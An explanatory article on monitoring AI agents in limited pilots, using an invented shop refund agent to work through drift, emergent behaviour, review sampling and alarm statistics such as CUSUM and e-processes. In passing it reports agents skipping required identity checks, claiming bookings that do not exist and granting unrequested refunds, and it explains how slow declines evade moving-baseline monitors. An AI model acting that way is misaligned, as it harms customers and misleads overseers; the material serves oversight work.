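# Monitoring adaptation, drift and emergent behaviour of AI agents in controlled pilots

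## What a controlled pilot of an AI agent is and what is watched in it

A controlled pilot of an AI agent is a trial in which an organisation gives the agent real work but restricts its users, tasks, permissions or running time, and supervises it more closely than it intends to later. At the end, the organisation decides whether to expand the agent's use, keep it at the same level or stop it. Organisations run pilots because tests before release cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and because an agent can change while it works.

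An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Definitions vary. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes agents by their usual parts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). These include a model, written instructions, a memory and tools. IMDA also distinguishes what an agent may do from how freely it decides when and how to do it, and a pilot can limit either.

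In an invented example, an online shop has an agent handle 200 refund requests a day for 30 days, or 6,000 in total. Its tools resemble those in a worked example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One tool checks the customer's identity, another fetches the refund policy, a third pays out up to $100 and a fourth sends a confirmation. Larger or unclear claims go to staff.

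### What one run leaves in the logs

A run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish, together with the log of its steps. Engineers also call the log a transcript, a trajectory or, as in OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a trace. For a refund it might hold, in order:

- the customer's message about a broken kettle
- the agent's written reasoning
- a call to the identity tool, and the tool's reply that the email address matches the order
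- a call that fetches the policy, and the policy text
- a payment call for $40, and the payment system's receipt
- the final answer to the customer

An agent processes a refund in a handful of steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that agents that repair software often need more than 40 steps, and that the log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

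The log still leaves out the outcome, which Anthropic defines as the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. It can also refund the correct amount without checking who was asking. Huo and colleagues hold that many failures show only in the log, and they recommend automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls. Anthropic is more cautious about checking the sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid ways through a task that no designer anticipated, and a test that accepts only one order of calls marks that good work as failure. Much of the disagreement goes away once a team separates the steps its policy requires from those that are merely usual. For a refund, the identity check is required, but the agent can fetch the policy before or after it looks up the order.

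### Between the test and full deployment

Before release, a team runs the agent on prepared cases and grades the results against criteria it wrote in advance. The team can repeat these tests after every change without mistakes harming customers. According to Anthropic, the tests give false confidence when the prepared cases do not resemble real use. Live monitoring shows what people actually ask, but problems reach users before the company learns of them, and nobody supplies the correct answers for grading. A pilot has the same drawbacks as live monitoring but limits the damage. Full deployment removes those limits and reduces the extra supervision.

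*AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, lists conditions that a test environment leaves out: partial information, failing tools, users who change their behaviour, and workflows that evolve. These conditions are the reason for the advice to widen an agent's exposure gradually. IMDA suggests starting with trained users, a short list of trusted tools, or lower-risk internal systems, and Singapore's government technology agency rolled out coding agents in phases, as the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

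Somebody must also be able to end the trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition, explicit authority to stop, and a record of the exact versions, the volume of cases and the alerts. Restoring the old configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done in other systems, such as paying refunds, which the shop would have to recover separately.

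A pilot's results also depend on who oversees the agent. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for qualifying agents for company workflows, therefore evaluates the agent together with its oversight policy, the rules for when a person may step in. If staff approve every refund during a 30-day pilot and the shop then drops the approvals, the pilot hasn't tested the system the shop is now using.

### The stages of exposure

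Most schemes begin with shadow mode, in which the agent runs on real cases and the organisation records its outputs but does not act on them. Staff still decide all 200 refund cases a day, and the shop compares their decisions with the agent's. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls this the most important discipline of a pilot because it reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, adds that shadow runs supply realistic cases for later tests. However, customers never see the agent's replies, so the shop cannot learn how they would respond, or whether they would reword their claims once they found out what works.

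Next, a person must approve every action, so when the agent proposes a refund, no money moves until someone confirms it. This stops errors only while the person actually checks each proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that action-by-action approval is already becoming hard to sustain in industry, and cites Microsoft's position that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human. The World Economic Forum warns that reviewers tire and start to defer to the agent, and proposes rotating them and testing them on cases with known answers. If a shop's staff approve 99% of proposals, that rate alone doesn't show whether the agent is very good or the staff are very tired.

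With review afterwards, the agent pays the refund and a person reads the run later. Errors cost money before anyone sees them, so this suits actions the shop can reverse. With review of a sample, a person reads, say, 20 of the day's 200 runs, and the shop relies on automatic alerts and customer complaints to find errors in the other 180. Organisations can mix the stages. IMDA would keep approval for high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions even where the agent otherwise runs alone, so the shop might review a sample of refunds under $50 and approve each one above that.

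An agent can also move back to an earlier stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after IT systems, recommends returning an agent to shadow mode after a rise in unsupported actions or a change in what the monitoring covers. IMDA and the World Economic Forum developed their advice by consulting companies, agencies and experts, so it reflects what practitioners think is sensible and doesn't include measurements of how many failures each stage catches.

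### How an agent changes during a pilot

An adaptation path is a route by which an agent's behaviour changes during use. The refund agent has at least seven:

- **Growing or summarised context.** A long exchange outgrows the space the model can read, software condenses it, and the line about unopened items drops out of the summary.
- **Stored memories.** The agent keeps notes on past cases, and the notes link refunds with five-star ratings.
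- **New tools or saved procedures.** The agent saves a "quick refund" routine that leaves out the policy lookup.
- **Retraining.** The shop trains the model on last month's approved cases, including those that staff approved by mistake.
- **A model replaced by its supplier.** The supplier swaps in a new version overnight, and it reads "damaged" more generously.
- **Users who supervise less.** The employee who read every proposal in week one clicks through them in week three.
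- **A changed mix of cases.** After the holidays, claims for unwanted gifts crowd out claims for late parcels.

The memory example follows one in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), where a service agent learns a biased link between refunds and good feedback and begins to offer refunds that no customer requested. This can happen without an attacker or false information. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that legitimate content can become unsafe when an agent reuses it beyond the conditions under which it was valid. For example, an agent might read an accurate note that staff once paid a customer without a receipt and wrongly treat it as a rule for later cases.

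Adaptation also complicates testing a version before using it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes treating each version produced by adaptation during a live trial as a new candidate, unless a separately justified protocol covers the learning. Under this rule, an agent that writes a memory after every case would produce 6,000 candidates in the refund pilot. The shop can freeze the memory and forgo the learning, or let the agent learn and monitor the effects.

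Lax supervision or a new mix of cases can change the results even when the agent's software stays the same. Suppose 80% of claims are simple and the agent gets 2% of those wrong, while 20% are complicated and it gets 10% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, or about seven cases a day. If complicated claims rise to 40%, the rate becomes 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, or about ten a day, although the agent handles each kind of claim as before. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) uses the standard statistical terms data drift, for a change in which cases arrive, and concept drift, for a change in the relation between a case and its answer. Concept drift would occur if the shop extended its return period, so that a refusal that was correct yesterday would be wrong today.

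### Drift and emergent behaviour

Drift, in the broader sense that matters for a pilot, is a lasting change in behaviour or results relative to a stated baseline. It includes improvements and changes that someone intended. The baseline is the record of earlier behaviour that a team compares later behaviour with. It is fixed if the team sets it once, for instance from the first five days (1,000 refund cases), and moving if the team keeps updating it from recent data.

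The word "lasting" excludes ordinary scatter, the variation in a language model's answers to the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) confusingly calls this scatter "baseline behavioural drift", but it is right to measure it, because nobody can tell a change from noise without knowing the scatter. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) applies "drift" to a single run, starting after the last step at which the run still matches a faithful way of doing the task. In a pilot, that is one failed run, and drift begins when such runs become more common. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift sets in after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from simulated workflows, so it is a poor forecast for a live pilot.

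Emergent behaviour is behaviour, in one agent or a group, that nobody specified and that tests of the separate parts did not show. (Researchers also use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that appear as models grow larger.) For groups, the World Economic Forum notes that a whole system can breach policy even when every component holds a valid certificate. IMDA gives the example of a factory where some agents manage machines and others manage stock, and their interaction leaves one machine short of stock and causes a bottleneck.

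Some cases are hard to classify because a behaviour can be both drift and emergent. Suppose the refund agent's time per case falls from 40 seconds to 25 over the month because it has begun to skip the identity check. This is drift, since nearly every baseline run includes the check, though it will look like progress to anyone who tracks only speed. Whether it is also emergent depends on the cause. If the supplier replaced the model, and the new model also skips the check on prepared test cases, then testing the model alone reveals the behaviour and the case is only drift. If the model performs the check when it has no memories, and the memory holds only accurate notes about quick, well-rated cases, then the skipping comes from the combination of model and memory, and the case is both drift and emergent.

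Now suppose the shop also runs a goodwill agent, which sends a $20 voucher to anyone whose parcel came late. The refund agent's rules let it pay back $20 for the same delay. Both agents passed their tests and follow their rules, but customers with late parcels are compensated twice. This is emergent behaviour without drift. If both agents started on the same day, the baseline already includes the double payments, so an alarm that looks for departures from the baseline won't detect them. To find them, somebody has to compare the results with what the shop wanted.

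### The three questions of monitoring

Monitoring a pilot therefore has to answer what changed, whether the change is bad, and whether anyone would notice in time.

To detect changes and failures, a team computes indicators, which are quantities derived from runs or their results, such as the share of runs with an identity check, the average payout or the share of cases that go to staff. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* adds how often people overrule the agent and how often they have to undo its work.

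Judging whether a change is bad requires a standard from outside the agent. A lower average payout may mean that the agent overpays less often, or that it turns away more honest customers. The shop can ask an experienced employee to read the runs, or it can use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's runs. A model judge can score 200 logs a day without tiring, but it can be wrong, and its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, just as the agent's supplier can.

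Noticing a change or failure depends on the alarm threshold, the value of an indicator at which a person has to look or the agent has to stop. A false alarm sounds when nothing relevant has changed or failed. Detection delay is the time, or the number of runs, between a change and the alarm it causes. If the agent starts skipping the identity check on the morning of day 12 and the alarm comes on the morning of day 15, the delay is three days, or 600 runs. A missed failure is one that no alarm, reviewer or user report reveals in time to act on it. The time available depends on the failure. The shop can correct a wrongly refused refund a week later with an apology, while money paid to an impostor may become impossible to recover within an hour.

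## Statistical theory: what a pilot of a given size can detect, and how fast

Before a pilot starts, a team can partly calculate its chance of noticing a failure in time. That chance depends on the number of cases, the share that people review and the alarm threshold. The refund pilot, with 200 cases a day for 30 days, is small enough to work through by hand.

### When reviewers find no failures

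Suppose reviewers read n cases and every one is correct. If each case fails with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a 90% bound, the 3 becomes 2.3, and for a 99% bound it becomes 4.6.

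Doctors use the rule for complications they haven't seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples above 30, at a time when surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. Drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

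If staff check all 6,000 refunds and find nothing wrong, the bound is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. If they check a random 5%, or 300 cases, and find nothing wrong, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A failure rate of 1% would mean 60 wrong refunds in the month, so the shop could have a serious problem even if the sample is clean. The true bound is very slightly lower, because staff never draw the same case twice. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, makes this point about its own samples.

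Random samples also often miss failures that occur only a few times. If the agent makes six bad mistakes in the whole pilot and staff read a random 5% of cases, they have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95^6) of reading at least one of the mistakes. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read 39% of all cases, or about 2,360.

Reviewers can read a failed case and miss the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for events when a report says there were none. If reviewers recognise 85% of the failures they read, reviewing 6,000 cases provides only as much evidence as reviewing 5,100 perfectly. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) also accounts for limited review capacity. In its worked example, reviewers can read 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the failures among them. If there are 1,644 cases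 a day, they catch 0.85 × 600/1,644, or 31% of all failures. The company in the example needs to catch 75%, which would take 1,451 reviews a day.

A 95% bound can also be wrong. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a benchmark of workflows with tools, includes a case where the true probability was known. A scheduler that chose steps at random had a 1 in 70 chance of completing a certain kind of task, but it failed in all 256 independent attempts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/256, or 1.2%, which is below the true 1.4%. The probability of 256 straight failures was about 2.5%, so a company that runs many pilots should expect a bound to be wrong in this way at some point.

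An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. A shop that plans for 60 wrong refunds because a sample with no errors could not rule them out may be planning for a problem it doesn't have. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, criticise the use of cautious upper limits in later decisions for this reason, and recommend combining the data with what people already know about the failure. For the refund agent, that could include the error rate of the staff who did the work before, or the agent's results on prepared cases. But an agent new to real customers may fail in ways that neither record covers.

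To compare two possible failure rates, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) divides the chance of a clean record at the higher rate by its chance at the lower one. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean cases give a ratio of 0.77, which hardly changes the odds. By the same formula, 300 clean refunds give 0.86, while full review of 6,000 clean refunds gives 0.05, which cuts the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of 20. When the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 cases still favours 0.5%, because a rate of 1% would produce about five.

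### Cases that fail together, and agents that change

The rule of three treats every case as a separate test, but refund claims are often related. If a supplier ships a faulty batch of kettles, dozens of customers send nearly the same message, and an agent that misreads the policy for one will probably misread it for the rest. In the extreme case, claims arrive in groups of 20 and the agent gets either all or none of a group wrong. The 6,000 cases amount to 300 tests, and the bound after full review is 1% instead of 0.05%.

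*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds the same problem in developers' safety reports, where some of the counts are of repeated attempts at one task and can't simply be treated as independent trials. It adds that a 0% reported without the number of trials may be rounded, so it doesn't establish that there were no failures. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists further reasons why a deployed model's cases depend on one another: users adapt to earlier answers, the documents it retrieves change, and results from its tools feed into later work.

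Change during the pilot is a bigger problem, because a clean record is evidence only about the agents that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model after day 15, only the last 3,000 cases concern the version that the shop would go on using. If reviewers check all of these and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If they check a 5% sample and find none, it is 2%. An agent might also work perfectly for 27 days and then start to fail in 0.5% of cases. It would handle 600 more refunds before the pilot ends, and the chance that all of them are correct is 0.995^600, about 5%. So 6,000 clean cases are consistent with a current failure rate of 0.5%, ten times the upper bound of 0.05% given by the rule of three.

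Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that if an agent's failure probability can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, earlier cases carry no information about the next one. A team that wants to keep its bound on that probability therefore has to freeze the agent or assume that changes are rare or slow enough for monitoring to catch them.

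### Control charts

A control chart detects changes in an indicator by plotting it over time and raising an alarm when it crosses a limit. Shewhart introduced these charts for factories in the 1920s (Wang and Xie, 2022, *Sequential change-point detection*). The simplest version uses only the latest value.

A natural indicator for the refund agent is the number of times a day that staff correct its work. Suppose the agent handles 200 cases a day and staff correct 2% of them, an average of four a day. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events is e^(−m) × m^k / k! when the average is m. With an average of 4, the chance of ten or more corrections in a day is 0.81%, so an alarm set at ten goes off falsely about once in 120 days. If the average doubles to 8, that chance rises to 28% a day, and the alarm takes an average of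 1/0.28, or about 3.5 days, to detect the change. An alarm set at eight detects it in 1.8 days on average but gives a false alarm about every 20 days.

| Alarm when daily corrections reach | Average time between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm in 30 days | Average delay if corrections rise to 8 a day | Average delay if they rise to 6 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 days | 79% | 1.8 days | 3.9 days |
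| 10 | 120 days | 22% | 3.5 days | 12 days |
| 12 | 1,090 days | 3% | 8.9 days | 50 days |

These delays are averages, and some delays are much longer. With the alarm threshold at ten, a doubled rate has about a one in ten chance of going unnoticed for a week, during which the agent handles 1,400 refunds. The right threshold for the shop depends on how the cost of a needless investigation compares with the cost of another day of wrong refunds.

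These figures assume that the shop knows its normal rate. Wang and Xie make the same assumption in their tutorial because there is usually plenty of data from before the change, but a pilot has little. If the shop takes its baseline from the first five days and counts 20 corrections, the true average could easily be 5 a day instead of 4, and an alarm at ten would then go off falsely about every 31 days. A moving baseline would improve the estimate as data arrive, though it can also absorb a slow drift. Uneven days also make false alarms more frequent. If corrections average 2 on half the days and 6 on the others, the overall average is still 4, but false alarms come about every 24 days.

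The chart also detects only increases in corrections. A decrease can mean either that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped reading. With a mean of four corrections a day, the probability of a day with none is e^(−4), or 1.8%, so two or three such days in a month are a reason to check on the reviewers.

### Adding up small excesses: CUSUM

A chart of single days is slow to find small, lasting changes, as the last column of the table shows. Each day it discards everything that happened before, which *SPC slides 7*, a university lecture on quality control, gives as the reason for using a cumulative sum instead. Page proposed this method, CUSUM for short, in 1954. It adds up how far each count exceeds a reference value and never lets the total fall below zero. With a reference value of 5, the rule for the refund agent is

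S = max(0, S + x − 5)

where x is the day's corrections and S starts at zero. The alarm goes off when S passes 7. Here is a week in which something seems to have gone wrong:

| Day | Corrections | Calculation | New S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 5 = −1, reset to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 + 7 − 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 + 5 − 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 + 8 − 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 + 7 − 5 | 8 |

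S passes 7 on day six, although no single day reaches ten. The reset matters because the shop does not know when a change will begin. Without it, a good first fortnight would leave S far below zero, and later failures would first have to bring it back up. Resetting makes S equal to the largest excess over any stretch of days ending today.

The 5 comes from comparing how probable each count is if the average has risen to 6 with how probable it is if the average is still 4. For a count of x, the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is x × ln(6/4) − 2, or about 0.41 × (x − 4.9). Subtracting 5 from each count and adding up the results is therefore close to adding up the evidence for a rise to 6. To look for a doubling to 8, the shop would subtract about 5.8.

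Modelling S as a Markov chain on the whole numbers gives the CUSUM rule's performance. The rule has a false alarm about every 170 days, and it detects a doubling in 3.3 days and a rise to 6 in about 8 days. The single-day alarm at ten takes 12 days to detect a rise to 6 and has more false alarms. The two rules detect a doubling at nearly the same speed, so a team that worries only about sudden collapses gains little from CUSUM.

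Page also proposed a way to judge such rules. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to the statistician Gary Lorden, describes how Page measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs, and detection by the average delay when the change is present from the start. The first measure, now called the average run length to false alarm, is the average number of observations before the first alarm if nothing changes. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. The single-day alarm at ten has an average run length to false alarm of 120 days.

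Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, looked for rules that are the best possible in a demanding sense. A change may come at any time, and the data just before it may happen to be as unhelpful as they can be. For CUSUM, the worst case is that S stands at zero when the change begins. Lorden required a minimum average run length and asked how small the worst average delay could then be. As false alarms become very rare, the smallest achievable delay approaches

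ln(average run length) / D

where D is the average evidence that one observation provides after the change. Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches this limit, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal, as Wang and Xie report. For a doubling from 4 to 8 corrections, D is 8 × ln 2 − 4, or 1.55 per day, and a run length of 120 days gives 4.79/1.55, or 3.1 days. At such short run lengths the formula is only a rough guide, but the logarithm in it is useful to know. Making false alarms ten times rarer costs a well-tuned CUSUM about 1.5 extra days. Moving the single-day alarm from 10 to 12 makes them nine times rarer and costs more than five.

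The proofs assume that the team knows how the indicator behaves both before and after the change. Itkin (2026) shows in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* that practice can fall far short of this. Itkin used change detection to find where a language model's answer starts to contain made-up content, allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens. Lorden's formula gave a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detector needed 11 to 13 tokens for the cases it caught, and every detector caught less than a third of all cases. The main cause was the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the information in its inputs. This suggests that a pilot team should look for a more informative indicator before trying to improve the alarm rule.

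### Checking every day

CUSUM's threshold already accounts for daily checks, but with ordinary significance tests the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if a team runs it once. If the team runs it on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. When each test reuses all the data so far, the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. Rolling z-tests, which compare the latest days with a recent average and are common in monitoring software, have the same problem, so a team should measure their false-alarm rate on its own logs.

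The same thing happens inside a single run when software checks every step. In Itkin's data an answer has about 120 tokens, so keeping the chance of a false alarm to 1% per answer requires a rate of about 0.01% per token. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, studied this problem in agents that answer questions with tools. After each tool call, a second model estimated the probability that the run would succeed. A simple rule, meant to stop no more than 40% of successful runs, stopped any run whose estimate ever dropped below 0.4. On one dataset it stopped 60% of the successful runs.

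Their remedy builds on e-processes, which are easiest to understand as bets against a claim. For the refund agent, the claim is that each case has at most a 2% chance of needing a correction. The stake starts at 1. After each case, it doubles if staff corrected the case and is multiplied by 0.96/0.98 if they did not. When the chance is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. When the chance is lower, the stake shrinks on average. An e-process is a running stake like this one, whose expected value is at most 1 whenever anyone chooses to stop, as long as the claim is true.

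By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If a fair bet reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler could stop there and come out ahead on average, which is impossible with a fair bet. So the shop can raise an alarm at 20 and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the whole pilot, even if someone checks the stake after every refund. The cases need not be independent, as long as each one's chance of needing a correction, given everything before it, stays at or below 2% until something changes.

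Ville's guarantee holds only for exact bets, and Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate theirs from past runs. They therefore set the alarm threshold using a separate set of runs with known outcomes. On the same dataset and at the same setting, their method stopped 31% of good runs and caught 78% of bad ones. The simple rule had caught 84% of bad runs, so the better control of false alarms reduced detection by six percentage points. A few hundred labelled runs were enough, and a pilot of 6,000 can supply them in its first days, but the agent must then stay the same.

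A bet that runs from the first day is slow to detect a later change, because it loses money on normal days. A normal day, with four corrections in 200 cases, divides the stake by about 3.6, and a day with eight multiplies it by 4.9. Two days with eight corrections each are enough for an alarm at 20 from a fresh start, but after ten normal days it takes ten. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up all the stakes. If the shop starts a bet each morning and sounds the alarm when the sum reaches 120, the average run length to a false alarm is at least 120 days. Three days with eight corrections each then trigger the alarm, however long the quiet period before them. The guarantee is weaker than Ville's, since an average of 120 days still allows a false alarm within a 30-day pilot.

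Shin and colleagues tried the method on eight seasons of a basketball team's results, assuming little more than that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. Set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. Needing so few assumptions makes the method attractive for monitoring agents, because nobody has a reliable statistical model of their behaviour.

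Bets can also help a team decide when it has tested enough. Li and colleagues bound the probability that the next run contains a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. The team can check this bound after every run and stop once it is low enough. They tested the method on logs of real coding sessions, in which a model judge and automatic grouping had found 538 kinds of failure. Getting the bound below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions when every label was correct. When a cheaper, imperfect labeller did most of the labelling, people had to label only 896 sessions, but the method needed 8,943 sessions in total. A refund agent has fewer ways to go wrong than a coding agent and should need fewer runs. Still, a bound of 10% is modest, and it does not measure how harmful the unseen failures are.

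### Many indicators at once

Monitoring dashboards usually track more than one indicator, and each one adds false alarms. Suppose the shop tracks 40, such as corrections, average payout, time per case and the share of runs with an identity check, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day. The shop can then expect 12 false alarms in the month. If the indicators are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.99^40, or 67%, so about a third of days will have at least one.

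Indicators such as time per case and number of tool calls tend to rise together, so their false alarms often fall on the same day. The share of days with a false alarm is then usually lower than the third expected if all 40 indicators were independent. However the indicators are related, the daily chance of any false alarm cannot exceed 40 × 1%, or 40%. Allowing each indicator a false-alarm chance of 1%/40, or 0.025%, therefore keeps the daily chance of any false alarm at or below 1%. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* splits its error allowance in this way between two stages of checking, so that it need not assume they fail independently.

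Adjusting for the number of indicators makes single-day charts much slower. The alarm threshold for corrections would have to rise from 10 to about 13 a day, and the average delay after a doubling would grow from 3.5 days to about 16, more than half the pilot. The delay grows much less for methods that accumulate evidence. Shin and colleagues prove that the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, regardless of how the indicators depend on one another. The shop can therefore run one for each of its 40 indicators and sound the alarm when their average reaches 120. If only the corrections double, to eight every day, the alarm comes on the sixth day instead of the third.

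## The baseline problem: telling intended learning from unwanted drift

CUSUM and similar alarm rules assume that normal behaviour stays the same until something goes wrong. But an organisation that gives an agent a memory wants the agent's behaviour to change. The refund agent should handle its 5,000th claim better than its first, and if it does, its runs will no longer resemble those of the first week. With a fixed baseline, this improvement sets off alarms. A moving baseline avoids those alarms, but it also adjusts to any decline that is slow enough, so the decline goes undetected.

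### Fixed and moving limits on agents that learn

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both kinds of baseline on a simulated group of five agents. The agents had to answer 50 questions. Forty had permanent answers, such as who wrote the Declaration of Independence, and ten had changing answers, such as today's weather. Each agent started with its own share of the answers in memory and could learn the rest only by questioning the others. Agents with updatable memory stored every new answer and favoured recent entries, while those with static memory ignored new answers to questions they thought they could already answer.

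Both kinds of agent got nearly all the permanent questions right. On the changing questions, agents with static memory soon fell to about 20% accuracy, roughly chance level, while agents with updatable memory did much better. Freezing the memory would make these agents easy to monitor but useless on the changing questions, which make up a fifth of the total.

To monitor the group, the researchers converted the agents' answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers lay close together. They measured the distances between all agents at all steps and reduced them to one number per step, which a control chart can track to show how the whole group changes. They calculated fixed limits from steps 100 to 300 and moving limits from the latest 200 steps. Healthy agents with updatable memory soon drifted out of the fixed limits and set off repeated false alarms, but they stayed largely within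 the moving limits.

The researchers then gave one agent a fault that made it answer wrongly more and more often, up to 75% of the time. When the fault reached full strength within 10 steps, the chart with moving limits raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the path stayed mostly within the limits, although the accuracy of the other four agents fell and did not recover. They also ran 100 repetitions each with a faster fault, a slow fault and no fault, using a simple lookup rule in place of the language model to save money. With limits five standard deviations wide, the slow fault was almost indistinguishable from no fault.

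### A decline that fits inside the window

The same thing can happen in the refund pilot. Suppose staff correct an average of four refunds a day until day 10, and the average then rises by 0.2 a day, reaching eight on day 30. The shop sets its alarm at the average of the previous ten days plus three times the square root of that average, which is three standard deviations for a Poisson count. When the average is four, the alarm is set at ten. The table compares this moving alarm with one that stays at ten, and ignores random variation in the ten-day average.

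| Day | True average | Average of previous ten days | Moving alarm at | Chance of a moving alarm that day | Chance of a fixed alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 11 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 12 | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| 25 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 14 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 30 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 15 | 1.7% | 28% |

Over the 20 days of decline, the fixed alarm has a 92% chance of going off at least once and the moving alarm has a 28% chance. If the agent had not changed, each alarm would still have a 15% chance of going off, so the moving alarm provides little information about whether the error rate has doubled.

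The moving alarm compares today's value with the average over a recent window, which is also rising. If the average grows by g a day and the window covers w days, the window's average lags behind today's by g × (w + 1)/2. Here that is 0.2 × 11/2 = 1.1 corrections, although the total rise is four. A longer window increases the lag, which makes slow declines easier to detect but also produces more alarms about learning.

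A moving baseline eventually absorbs sudden changes too. If daily corrections jump from four to eight on day 11, the baseline window contains only days at the higher rate by day 21. The alarm threshold has then risen to 17 corrections, and the chance of reaching it on any given day is 0.4%.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues prove a general version of this last result. If observations are independent and a lasting shift changes only their level, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate once the window contains only data from after the shift. This happens because subtracting the window's average also subtracts the shift. Replacing the simple chart with CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if CUSUM's reference value comes from the same window.

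They also prove that a slow enough decline can add up to a large total while the chance of an alarm stays arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. The proof caps the total and needs further assumptions about how faulty answers affect the monitored path. They state those assumptions without deriving them and acknowledge that independence does not hold even in their own simulation, so the simulation supports the theorem but is not strictly a case of it.

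According to their proof, when limits are fixed, a legitimate shift larger than the limits triggers an alarm with a probability approaching 1. This is too strong for a single observation, because if the scatter is symmetric, a shift that barely exceeds the limit triggers an alarm only about half the time. But the check is repeated, and after ten independent checks the chance of at least one alarm is 99.9%, so the conclusion holds in practice.

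Finally, Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. This is plausible for monitors that measure only how much behaviour has changed, because a good change and a bad change can be the same size. It is less clear for monitors that have other information, such as whether a customer was entitled to the refund. The researchers expect this conflict to remain even when a monitor has access to an agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they call this an open question.

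### Fixed limits for rules, moving limits for methods

A team can use different baselines for different behaviours. The refund agent must always check the customer's identity and never pay more than $100, so the shop can set fixed limits on both and raise an alarm after a single violation. The length of the agent's messages and the order in which it looks things up may change as it learns, so moving limits suit them better.

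This costs little to run, but somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the shop extends its return period, an old limit on late returns will raise alarms about correct refunds. The division also fails when a harmful change looks like a change of method. An agent that reads a little less of each complaint every day can stay within its moving limits until it misses important details. The shop can reduce this risk by also regularly comparing the agent's methods with those from the first week and asking someone to explain the difference.

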